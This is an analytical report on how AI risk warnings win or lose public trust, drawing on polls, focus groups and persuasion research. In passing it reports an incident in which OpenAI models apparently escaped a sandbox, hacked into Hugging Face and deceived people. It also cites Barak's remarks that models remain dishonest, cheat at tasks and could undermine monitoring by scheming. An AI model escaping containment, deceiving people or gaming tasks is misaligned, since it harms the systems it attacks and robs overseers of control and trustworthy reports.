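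The Wisconsin researchers also sorted people by their regard for science as an institution, which includes trust in scientific knowledge and willingness to defer to scientists. Among people with low regard, 53 percent thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 48 percent of those with high regard. The gap was much larger for benefits: 18 percent of people with low regard expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial to society, compared with 37 percent of those with high regard. Distrust of science seems to make people doubt AI's benefits more than its dangers.

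None of this shows which opinion came first. People who are afraid of AI for other reasons will distrust those who build it, and a general suspicion of powerful institutions could cause both the fear and the distrust. Still, ordinary worries and distrust of the companies explain the polls better than the idea that executives won people over by speaking against their own interests. Much of the worry existed before the executives' warnings, though the warnings may have given it a more extreme form.

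### What changed conservatives' minds in focus groups

Tests that vary the message can show more than polls can about whether the speaker matters. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarizes focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in the summer of 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they were reacting.

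The first round, on July 28 and 29, tested the message that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The danger had sounded like speculation in the first round, but it now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals. Engagious described the effect as "sizable" but didn't publish scores, the number of participants or any other measure of its size.

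In the focus groups, liberals were the ones who found the AI companies' leaders convincing, yet in the CBS News poll from May they were more likely than conservatives to say that these companies want more power for themselves. This is surprising if people need to trust a speaker to find a warning persuasive. Liberals may have taken the warnings as an admission of guilt from people they already suspected. They may also have been more worried to begin with, and so had less reason to look for a motive behind the warnings. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's.

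Besides the Hugging Face account, Engagious made other changes between the rounds. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which participants hadn't believed about themselves, with one about dehumanization, which did better. The new script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction or Hollywood, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films. The admission may have disarmed people who were about to make the same objection. Because no version changed only one thing, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the incident.

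Participants also heard only one account of the incident. The script described a model that escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and deceived people. Conservatives might have been less alarmed if they had also heard cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward's view that the agent had merely cheated at its task. The test shows that a vivid incident can make a larger danger plausible to people who dismiss executives' opinions, but such an incident may not be representative.

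The summary doesn't name a sponsor. It calls one script "pro-safety" and the other an "opposition script," and recommends a "compelling narrative" for safety rules, so the sponsor probably wanted such rules. The recommended narrative begins with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then turns to the Hugging Face incident, and only then to catastrophe. It ends with policies, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

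Warnings of catastrophe may not be needed to win support for those policies. In the first round, participants backed all six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of more regulation. Some liberals, including a woman who asked "Who's regulating the regulators?", doubted that anyone would enforce the rules properly.

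### Good news meets suspicion too

Engagious also tested a script in favor of rapid AI development. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, longevity, food production and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve the problem of its energy use, and they didn't see it as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

Engagious was apparently testing the other side's case for a client who wanted regulation, so the script may not have been the best the industry could have offered. But other evidence suggests its reception was fairly typical. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that voters were suspicious of leaders in government and technology who say AI will create economic growth that benefits everyone. In the same survey, 79 percent were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers who lose their jobs to AI.

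President Trump has dismissed warnings of extinction, but 60 percent of people who voted for him saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. His reassurance seems to have limited influence on his own voters on this subject, even though many of his supporters presumably trust him more than they trust AI executives. The Associated Press poll found that 67 percent of all adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

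People don't reject all good news about AI, however. A majority in the Annenberg survey expected benefits for medical research, which suggests that they find some claims believable. CBS News also found optimism about scientific advances in September, at the height of the warnings. Participants in the dial tests objected to promises of "miraculous" improvements in health and longevity, which go well beyond helping researchers make discoveries. The industry's speakers may lose credibility because they promise too much, as well as because they have something to sell.

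### Studies that put a warning in front of people

At a Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026, organizers matched the answers 89 participants gave before and after. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent, a large change for a single event. But the participants had chosen to attend, so they were probably more interested in the subject and more willing to be persuaded than most people. They also knew which answer the event favored, and some may have given it partly for that reason. The study had no control group, so it can't separate these influences from the effect of the arguments.

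In a 2025 experiment, the economists Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and a coauthor named Valenta assigned messages at random and found that it made little difference whether the source was a scientist or a journalist. This is compatible with Hovland and Weiss's findings, because they compared sources as far apart as Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. A scientist and a journalist differ much less, and neither has an obvious interest in frightening people. The result suggests that a journalist can pass on a warning about as effectively as a scientist, but it is little evidence of how people would respond to the same warning from OpenAI, MIRI or a paid YouTuber.

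Engagious's dial tests compared a warning from Musk, Altman and Amodei, executives with an obvious interest, with a description of an event. That comparison is useful to a campaign choosing what to put in its script. It can't show whether conservatives objected to these three executives in particular or would have been unmoved by anyone's opinion, because Engagious never gave one group the executives' warning and another group the identical warning from university researchers.

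### Hearing the same source again and again

The most common complaint about one-sided speakers is that people get tired of them, but no study so far appears to have measured what happens when people hear the same one-sided source on AI repeatedly. Milena Nikolova and Marco Angrisani studied in 2025 how news about AI affects trust, but they didn't follow an audience through a long run of warnings from one speaker. The dial tests and the Harvard event didn't measure this either.

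Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026 and found that their expectations for AI's effect on the country had hardly changed on average. Repeating such polls won't show how particular speakers affect people's views, because the survey didn't ask which speakers people had been listening to. Even if it had, regular followers of a group such as MIRI already differ from other people before they start following it. A better study would choose people at random, as Broockman and Kalla did when they paid Fox viewers to watch CNN. Some could watch weeks of videos from a single AI safety group, while others watched videos from several sources that disagree.

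The researchers would also need to report results separately for people who started out worried and people who didn't. If listeners reason like the skeptic and the worried listener in the earlier calculation, the unworried will lose a lot of trust in the speaker with each new alarm, and the worried will lose very little. An average across everyone could hide that difference.

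## Admitting the other side: balance, uncertainty and hope

Until somebody runs such an experiment on AI speakers, anyone who wants people to believe a warning about AI has to use methods from other fields. The oldest is the two-sided message, which gives arguments against the speaker's position as well as for it. A two-sided message is refutational if it also answers the opposing arguments. Psychologists have tested two-sided messages since the Second World War, and have found that the version people trust most isn't always the one that changes their minds.

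### Soldiers who expected a short war

In early 1945 the US Army worried that its soldiers expected Japan to surrender soon after Germany did. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, who studied soldiers' opinions for the Army, ran an experiment on the problem and described it in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). They played 428 soldiers one of two radio programs arguing that the war with Japan would last at least two years after Germany's defeat. About 200 other soldiers heard neither program. One program gave only reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances in the Pacific. The other gave the same reasons and spent about four extra minutes on reasons to expect a short one.

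The two programs were equally effective on average but persuaded different soldiers. The table shows the net share of soldiers who moved toward expecting a longer war, beyond any change among those who heard neither program.

| Soldiers | One-sided program | Two-sided program |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected a short war | 36% | 48% |
| Had already expected a long war | 52% | 23% |
| Hadn't finished high school | 46% | 31% |
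| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

These results suggest that a speaker should address objections when talking to doubters or educated people, but leave objections out when talking to supporters. Promising both sides also leads listeners to check for what is missing. The two-sided program didn't discuss whether the Soviet Union would help fight Japan, and soldiers noticed the omission more because the program seemed to cover all the arguments.

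In 1953 Lumsdaine and Irving Janis tested whether one-sided and two-sided messages still persuade people who later hear the opposing case. High school students heard a one-sided or two-sided program arguing that the Soviet Union couldn't make large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. A week later, some of them heard the opposite case. Among students who had heard the one-sided program, the net shift toward its position was 64 percent without the opposing case and only 2 percent with it. For the two-sided program, the figures were 69 and 61 percent. Almost anyone who hears a warning about AI will eventually hear someone dismiss it, so whether the warning still persuades people after that may matter more to AI speakers than the first impression it makes.

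### What the reviews of later experiments found

In a 1991 meta-analysis, Mike Allen found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages if they answered the opposing points, but less persuasive if they only mentioned them.

The largest review is by O'Keefe (1999), in *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*. It covers 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, a summary for general readers. O'Keefe measured credibility and persuasion separately, and treated advertisements separately from other messages. This is how two-sided messages compared with one-sided ones:

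| Type of two-sided message | Credibility | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Answers objections, not an advertisement | Higher | Higher |
| Only mentions objections, not an advertisement | No clear difference | Lower |
| Answers objections, advertisement (few studies) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Only mentions objections, advertisement | Higher | No clear difference |

O'Keefe also found that the audience's education and initial opinion made little difference, contrary to what the wartime study suggested. A speaker therefore has less reason than Hovland's group thought to give supporters a one-sided version.

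Outside advertising, merely mentioning an objection did not make a source more credible, and it made the message somewhat less persuasive. Advertisers did become more credible when they mentioned one, probably because people expect them to hide every flaw. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising likewise found that admitting a weakness made the source more credible, and that the effect on buyers depended on how much negative information an advertisement contained and how important that information was.

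Likelihood ratios show why an admission can raise trust without winning the argument. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be candid or one-sided. A candid speaker would mention a certain reassuring fact about an AI system 60 percent of the time, and a one-sided speaker only 5 percent of the time. After hearing the fact, the listener should be 92 percent confident that the speaker is candid. If the fact were trivial and a one-sided speaker would mention it half the time, that confidence would rise only to 55 percent.

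Suppose the speaker also raises an alarm, and candid and one-sided speakers raise alarms as often as the two sources in the earlier example did. A listener who starts with a 10 percent estimate of danger would go to 17 percent after the alarm alone. The extra trust from admitting the reassuring fact would raise that to 38 percent, but the fact is also evidence of safety. If it is twice as probable when the system is safe as when it is dangerous, the listener ends at 24 percent, so the admission has made the warning more persuasive. If it is four times as probable, the listener ends at 14 percent, and the speaker would have caused more alarm by leaving it out. Answering an objection well reduces its weight as evidence, which may be why refutational messages do better.

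None of these gains is large. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, found that choosing the better of two message designs typically has an effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly the difference between persuading 55 people in 100 and 45. Even when the researchers accounted for specific conditions, the design that worked better on average could plausibly do worse in a new study. A campaigner who adds a paragraph acknowledging the other side therefore can't count on it to help with any particular audience.

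### Telling people about a vaccine's drawbacks

Most experiments in these reviews measured opinions on matters where listeners had little at stake. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could test how candor affected people who were deciding whether to accept a new vaccine. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on representative samples of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague messages about a vaccine, while others read specific information about its good or bad features.

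Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. Authorities who say little to avoid alarming people may therefore lose trust without increasing acceptance.

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested balance on two subjects. They took persuasive texts from official British sources and rewrote them by five rules: inform rather than persuade, give both benefits and risks, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance. Their vaccine experiment, in April 2021, compared the two versions among 1,959 unvaccinated adults under 50. A second experiment,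 on building a nuclear power plant, had 1,034 participants. These are the average trust ratings, from 1 to 7:

| | Persuasive text | Balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine information | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| People who produced it | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| Nuclear power information | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| People who produced it | 4.35 | 4.63 |

The differences for nuclear power were small but statistically reliable, while those for vaccines could be due to chance. Prior opinion explains much of this contrast. In both experiments, people with negative or neutral views trusted the balanced text more, and people with negative views argued against it less in their heads. Supporters rated the two versions about equally. Only the most enthusiastic 14 percent of the vaccine sample trusted the persuasive text slightly more. Most participants in the vaccine experiment already favored vaccination, so there were fewer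 doubters to reassure.

Readers trusted the persuasive nuclear text less than the balanced one, but it produced more support for a new plant. This was true whatever people had thought of nuclear power beforehand. The vaccine texts made no difference to whether people intended to get vaccinated. Kerr and colleagues didn't measure support for the plant before people read the texts, so they couldn't tell whether the persuasive text had raised support or the balanced one had lowered it.

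Both persuasive texts said a technology was safe and useful. Nobody in these experiments read a persuasive warning, so it is a guess that balance would help an AI safety group in the same way. The guess is reasonable for trust, because people who doubt a message have similar reasons to suspect its source whether it promotes a technology or warns against it. If the nuclear result carries over too, a balanced warning would earn the group more trust from skeptics but less support for its policy.

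### A range costs less trust than a vague doubt

Speakers can also admit how much they don't know. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people to test whether this makes audiences trust speakers less. Participants read one of several versions of a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. One version gave only an estimate of 1,484,000. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third said there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower."

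The table shows the combined effects of each kind of uncertainty, in standard deviations (0.2 is small and 0.5 medium).

| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Statement that the number is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A range slightly lowered trust in the number, which is sensible, since a less certain number deserves less trust, but it had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague statement lowered both kinds of trust more. It also made people think the number was much more uncertain, probably because they had to guess how far off it might be. Doubling or halving the width of the range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was, so readers seem to notice that a range exists more than how wide it is.

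van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Readers who saw that the rate was between 3.7 and 4.1 percent noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Adding only the word "estimated" made no clear difference to anything. In the experiment on immigration, which divides the British public, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to uncertainty in the same way as everyone else.

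Warnings about AI concern the future, and people may judge uncertainty about the future differently from uncertainty about the present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, confirmed the pattern for current COVID-19 figures among 10,519 people in 12 countries. They then showed 2,309 people in Britain figures for either current or projected deaths. Giving a numerical range had little effect on trust in either case, while saying that a number was uncertain without saying by how much could lower trust in both the number and its source.

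A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI "between 5 and 20 percent" will therefore probably lose less trust than one who says nobody really knows. But a range for extinction mostly reflects somebody's judgment, whereas a range of deaths comes from data and a model. Listeners who realize this may treat the extinction numbers as false precision, though none of these experiments tested whether they do.

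The benefit of admitting uncertainty may appear only later, when the facts change. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government announcement about a vaccine. Some read that it was 60 percent effective and would let the government lift restrictions. Others read that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. All of them then learned that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40 percent effective.

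At first, people trusted the two announcements equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated. After the bad news, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but each fell further among people who had heard the confident version, by 0.34 standard deviations. The cautious speaker had also been wrong, since 40 percent is below the range of 50 to 70. Apparently, admitting the possibility of error limited the loss of trust and willingness even when the error was larger than the speaker had allowed for. But the confident speaker had also promised more, so the use of a range may not explain the whole difference.

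Speakers can also express too much doubt. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its statement on vaccines and autism from saying there was no link to saying a link couldn't be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that in an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans, those who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the health authority less. CIDRAP's *Words matter* adds that the effect was similar whatever people's politics.

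The researchers concluded that speakers should express only as much doubt as the evidence warrants. Experts do disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so a speaker can accurately say so. But expressing the same doubt about whether AI systems have ever deceived people in tests would be misleading, because researchers have documented many cases. A skeptic who calls catastrophe impossible expresses too little doubt and risks losing trust, as the confident vaccine announcer did.

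### Dire warnings and added hope

Many climate campaigners came to believe that frightening people makes them stop listening. An influential source of this belief is *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), by the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They gave 97 students one of two articles about global warming. Both began with the same facts, but one went on to describe terrible consequences and the other possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more skeptical of global warming after reading the dire article and less skeptical after the hopeful one. Feinberg and Willer reasoned that the dire article contradicted these students' belief that innocent people don't suffer without reason, and that the students rejected the facts to protect this belief. In a second study, with 45 people, the researchers primed some participants to see the world as just, and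 those participants became more skeptical after watching dire videos.

Larger studies give less reason to fear this reaction. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of frightening messages, mostly about health, with about 27,000 participants in total. The messages generally changed attitudes and behavior as intended, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages reliably backfired. Messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. In a 2024 study, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues compared 11 short climate interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message increased sharing of climate information the most, by 12 percent. But none of the interventions made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less.

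These results suggest that a frightening message can spread well without leading people to make an effort. The evidence for adding a remedy is also clearer than the evidence for adding good news. Someone told that AI could kill everyone may be more likely to act if they then hear about a bill before Congress than if they hear that AI may also cure cancer.

AI campaigners disagree about whether the threat of extinction can motivate the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilizing people in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Trippenbach and two of his coauthors work for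 organizations that try to influence public opinion or policy on AI, but they fear extinction too, so they wouldn't obviously have wanted this result.

Trippenbach and colleagues measured how likely a theme was to mobilize people, not whether people trusted the speaker. Their explanation also conflicts with the research on fear, since many effective health warnings remind people of death. They themselves discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion, and argue that viewers could relate to it because millions still remembered bombed cities. If they are right, unfamiliarity is a bigger obstacle than fear. That fits the focus group results, in which a description of the Hugging Face incident succeeded and executives' warnings failed. A conversation that gives both sides can also leave an audience more worried, as the Harvard event did.

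### Two attempts at balance

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has presented the two sides in separate essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he described how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. He wrote that Anthropic had mostly talked about risks until then because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while work on the risks could change what happens. He also worried that companies praising AI sound like propagandists, and that talk of a transformed world can seem grandiose or like science fiction. But he thought most people underestimated both the benefits and the risks, and that people need hope as well as fear to motivate them.

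In January 2026 he turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejected "doomerism," by which he meant treating AI risk almost as a religion, and blamed sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about the risks, proposed defenses against each of them, and said humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively and carefully. Pairing each danger with a defense fits the research on fear.

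The essays are less useful as evidence of candor. A company that sells AI has an obvious reason to praise it, so readers learn little about Amodei's honesty from the first essay. Anyone who reads only one essay also gets mainly one side. Critics who share MIRI's views complained that the second essay began by caricaturing them. A two-sided message has to state the other side in terms its supporters would accept, or the speaker will lose trust among the people whose objections it mentions.

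Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, gave both good and bad news in a short post, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026). He wrote that alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, was improving by several measures as models became more capable. The most important good news, in his view, was that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, which allows developers to use some models to monitor others. But he also wrote that alignment wasn't improving fast enough to match the rising stakes, and that models were still dishonest and cheated at tasks. The worst news, in his view, was that society was unprepared for AI and that governments and institutions were doing too little about it.

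Barak also answered objections. He replied to people who think current models are aligned well enough to finish the research themselves that the work needs many rounds of experiments, and that companies will meanwhile use AI for riskier and riskier jobs. He called society's lack of preparation perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he considers a pause impractical and doubts that governments would use the time well. By O'Keefe's results, answering objections this way should work better than listing pros and cons. Barak also says in the post's title that the graphs are fake and calls its contents his intuitions, so readers know how much evidence is behind them.

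Barak also said what would undermine his good news. If models began to scheme, he wrote, it would be hard even to measure their alignment, so researchers have to keep checking. A reader who learned four months later that OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face would have had less reason to feel misled than if Barak had only announced that alignment was going well. He may want to reassure readers because he works for OpenAI, but his bad news includes failures of the technology that OpenAI sells. No published experiment appears to have tested how readers respond to his post or to Amodei's essays.

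### Whether to caveat a warning

Safety advocates disagree about whether their own side should admit more uncertainty. Some think MIRI damages everyone's credibility by sounding certain. One of them argued that claiming a more than 99 percent chance of doom sounds crazy to most people and lets opponents mock "doomers" without addressing the danger. This critic wanted MIRI to say instead that experts' estimates range from about 1 to 99 percent, so nobody knows whether building superintelligence is safe. The critic thought this would be enough to persuade most people that companies should stop and find out.

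A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the group's leaders really are sure, so it would be dishonest for them to say otherwise. MIRI also doesn't claim to speak for experts in general. Both points are fair, but speakers can report their own confidence and also mention that most experts disagree. A listener who hears about the disagreement from MIRI has less reason to suspect MIRI of reporting bias than one who learns of it later from an opponent.

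The experiments mostly support the critics on trust. Batteux's confident announcer lost more trust when new evidence arrived, and Kerr's doubtful readers trusted the balanced texts more. The advice to say "nobody knows" is riskier, because vague statements of uncertainty lowered trust in the source while ranges hardly did. Listeners may also take a range as wide as 1 to 99 percent as an admission of ignorance. The experiments provide less evidence that caution would also make people more worried right away. Batteux found no initial difference between the announcements, and Kerr's balanced nuclear text won less support than the persuasive one.

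In the summer of 2025, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for expressing alarm plainly in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He wrote that if a speaker acts as though it is embarrassing to believe that AI will kill everyone, listeners will treat it as embarrassing. He described a dinner where other guests, urged to speak their minds, told an elected official only that future AI might help Iran develop nuclear material. The official answered that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

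Soares also cited SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it, and a friend of Soares who had helped draft it concluded that a milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was already too mild, because people who believed everyone was about to die would ask for more than annual reports. "People can often tell when you're being fishy," he wrote. He admitted that the veto fit both explanations and so couldn't settle the argument.

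His main evidence was the praise his book had received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Soares acknowledged that this evidence was selective. Few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising but pointed out that bluntness might have worked in 2025 and still failed in 2023.

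The endorsements show that some respected people will publicly support a blunt warning. They don't show whether the public trusts it, or whether a more cautious book would have received fewer endorsements. But Soares's complaint about hiding one's real concern has some experimental support, because vague reassurances lowered trust in Petersen's experiment. Someone who fears extinction but talks only about Iran is vague in a similar way. The difference is that this speaker is hiding a worry from people who might share it, while the health authorities were hiding a drawback.

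Soares and the critics of certainty disagree less than they seem to. He defended frank content but acknowledged that an arrogant or overconfident manner can cause a backlash. A speaker can say frankly that AI may well kill everyone and still give a range. Soares has complained that advocates who are asked how bad things look get lost in whether the chance of disaster is 25 or 90 percent, and convey only hesitation. The experiments suggest that advocates could simply answer "somewhere between 25 and 90 percent, and either is far too high," which gives the uncertainty as numbers and makes their opinion clear.

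Other advocates think caveats have already done serious harm. One argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's title won the public's attention in 2025, and that the safety community then lost it by adding qualifications and describing scenarios in which everything turns out fine. This advocate proposed first frightening people with short, simple messages, then explaining the complications once they were paying attention.

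Some evidence supports the first stage. The gloomy climate message spread best, and O'Keefe found that mentioning objections without answering them makes a message less persuasive. But he also found that answering them makes it more persuasive, so advocates could have replied to the book's critics without weakening its message. There is no such evidence that caveats caused the loss of attention. Interest in news stories usually fades anyway, and nobody has compared interest in the book between people who heard the caveats and people who didn't.

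A plan to frighten people first and qualify the message later could go wrong at the second stage. Most of the students who had heard only one side about Soviet bombs abandoned its position when they heard the other, and Batteux's confident announcer lost more trust than the cautious one. Advocates who followed the plan would be contradicting their own earlier message. Opponents such as the industry's super PACs may contradict it sooner, since they have no reason to wait for the advocates to qualify it.

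## Changing who speaks and making claims checkable

Rewording a warning doesn't change who is giving it or why. Listeners who think MIRI or Anthropic is biased can hear a balanced message and still wonder what the speaker left out. Some people have therefore looked for speakers who have something to lose or who come from an opposing political camp. Others have tried to let outsiders check the evidence. Either approach should help if false claims are less likely than true ones to get such a speaker's backing or survive outside checks.

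### What a resignation can show

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested.

Giving up that equity is a costly signal, but outsiders can't easily tell how costly. His remaining OpenAI equity could also lose value if his warning leads to regulation. On the other hand, he hopes to work on explaining AI's near future to the public, according to Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), and fame will help him do that. Leaving a job is a smaller sacrifice for someone who already wants a different career.

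Coxon claimed that people in the industry fear extinction and that they are right to, but his colleagues could confirm only that the fear exists. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post about the affair (paddo, 2026), recounts that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan that was clearly on track. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. These statements make it hard to argue that Coxon invented his colleagues' fears.

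Their agreement is much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone. People at the same few companies read the same arguments and may have joined because those arguments had already convinced them, so their estimates are not independent. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make companies compromise it later.

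A single resignation would be weak evidence of danger even if everyone trusted the person who resigned. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of quitting in public alarm during a year if its technology is safe, and a 1 in 100 chance if it is dangerous. The chance that at least one person quits this way is 86 percent if the technology is safe and nearly 100 percent if it is dangerous. A listener who learns only that somebody has quit should therefore raise a 10 percent estimate of danger to about 11 percent. The number who quit is much more informative, since the listener should expect about two if the technology is safe and ten if it is dangerous.

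### The suspicion Coxon still met

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By September 13 his first post had 169 million views, by paddo's count, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon. That is plausible, but the public may also have been readier to listen because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer that their models had broken into real computer systems.

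Some critics thought the affair was a campaign. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called it a "psy op." Ough (2026) reported in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Parker Thayer, who researches political funding, noticed that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had promoted the thread within minutes. Thayer added that some donors who support such people have also invested in Anthropic, and described the thread as the start of a well-funded effort to help Democrats regulate AI.

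The launch was planned. *The Wall Street Journal* published an article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared. Paddo calls this an ordinary press embargo, which anyone leaving with a message would arrange. The planning shows that Coxon wanted attention, but a sincere person with an urgent warning would want it too.

Goertzel, a veteran AI developer, made a better objection. He accepted that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but argued that Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on or fund AI safety, before he worked at an AI company. Goertzel's evidence includes a 2021 fellowship at a London college for people who want to change politics and a reported scholarship from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, though he acknowledges that the recipient records no longer seem to be public.

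This is an accusation of knowledge bias, and giving up equity doesn't rebut it. If Coxon already feared AI before he joined OpenAI, his resignation is weaker evidence of what he saw there. It is still some evidence, because his years at the two companies could have reassured him and apparently didn't.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the resignation made the public trust him or other people who warn about AI. The *Politico* poll from the following week asked about executives' sincerity and had no earlier figure for comparison.

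### Allies from opposite parties

Politicians who seldom agree also reacted to Coxon's thread. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Fortune reported. Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican senator, called the thread "scary as hell," according to paddo. Cruz's reaction is more informative because Sanders was already drafting his bill. But most of the dozens of members of Congress who called for action were Democrats, Ough noted, so the response was less bipartisan than those two reactions suggest.

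Campaigners have also deliberately assembled such alliances. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. In 2026 Bannon and Sanders both backed a declaration of priorities for AI.

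Neither document shows that its supporters expect extinction. The 2025 statement lists extinction last among concerns that include economic obsolescence and lost freedoms, so a person could sign it out of concern for workers or civil liberties. A declaration of priorities requires even less agreement about the danger, because supporters can care about different items on it. Campaigners who present the names as a list of people who fear extinction would overstate what the signatures show.

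An alliance that includes Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders should impress listeners because no single party's interest explains it. However, both men distrust large corporations, which could explain why both want to restrain AI companies. An endorsement from Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI and has attacked the safety movement, would be much more surprising.

Alliances may work for a simpler reason. Baum and Groeling found that partisans respond mostly to their own side's politicians, so a statement signed by both Bannon and Rice gives Republicans and Democrats each someone they might listen to, even if the combination itself impresses nobody. It could also put off people who despise one of the signatories. An experiment could easily test these effects by comparing the same statement with different lists of names, but there seems to be no published one on these documents.

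### Evaluators inside the companies

Neither a resignation nor a list of signatures lets the public see a company's evidence. In an essay published four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei promised to let outsiders see more of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions.

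OpenAI announced similar agreements with four organizations in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The companies keep different powers over what the evaluators publish:

| Company | Evaluators | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six METR employees | Can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Anthropic | Others, including SecureBio and Accenture, with less access | Greater than over METR's reports |
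| OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

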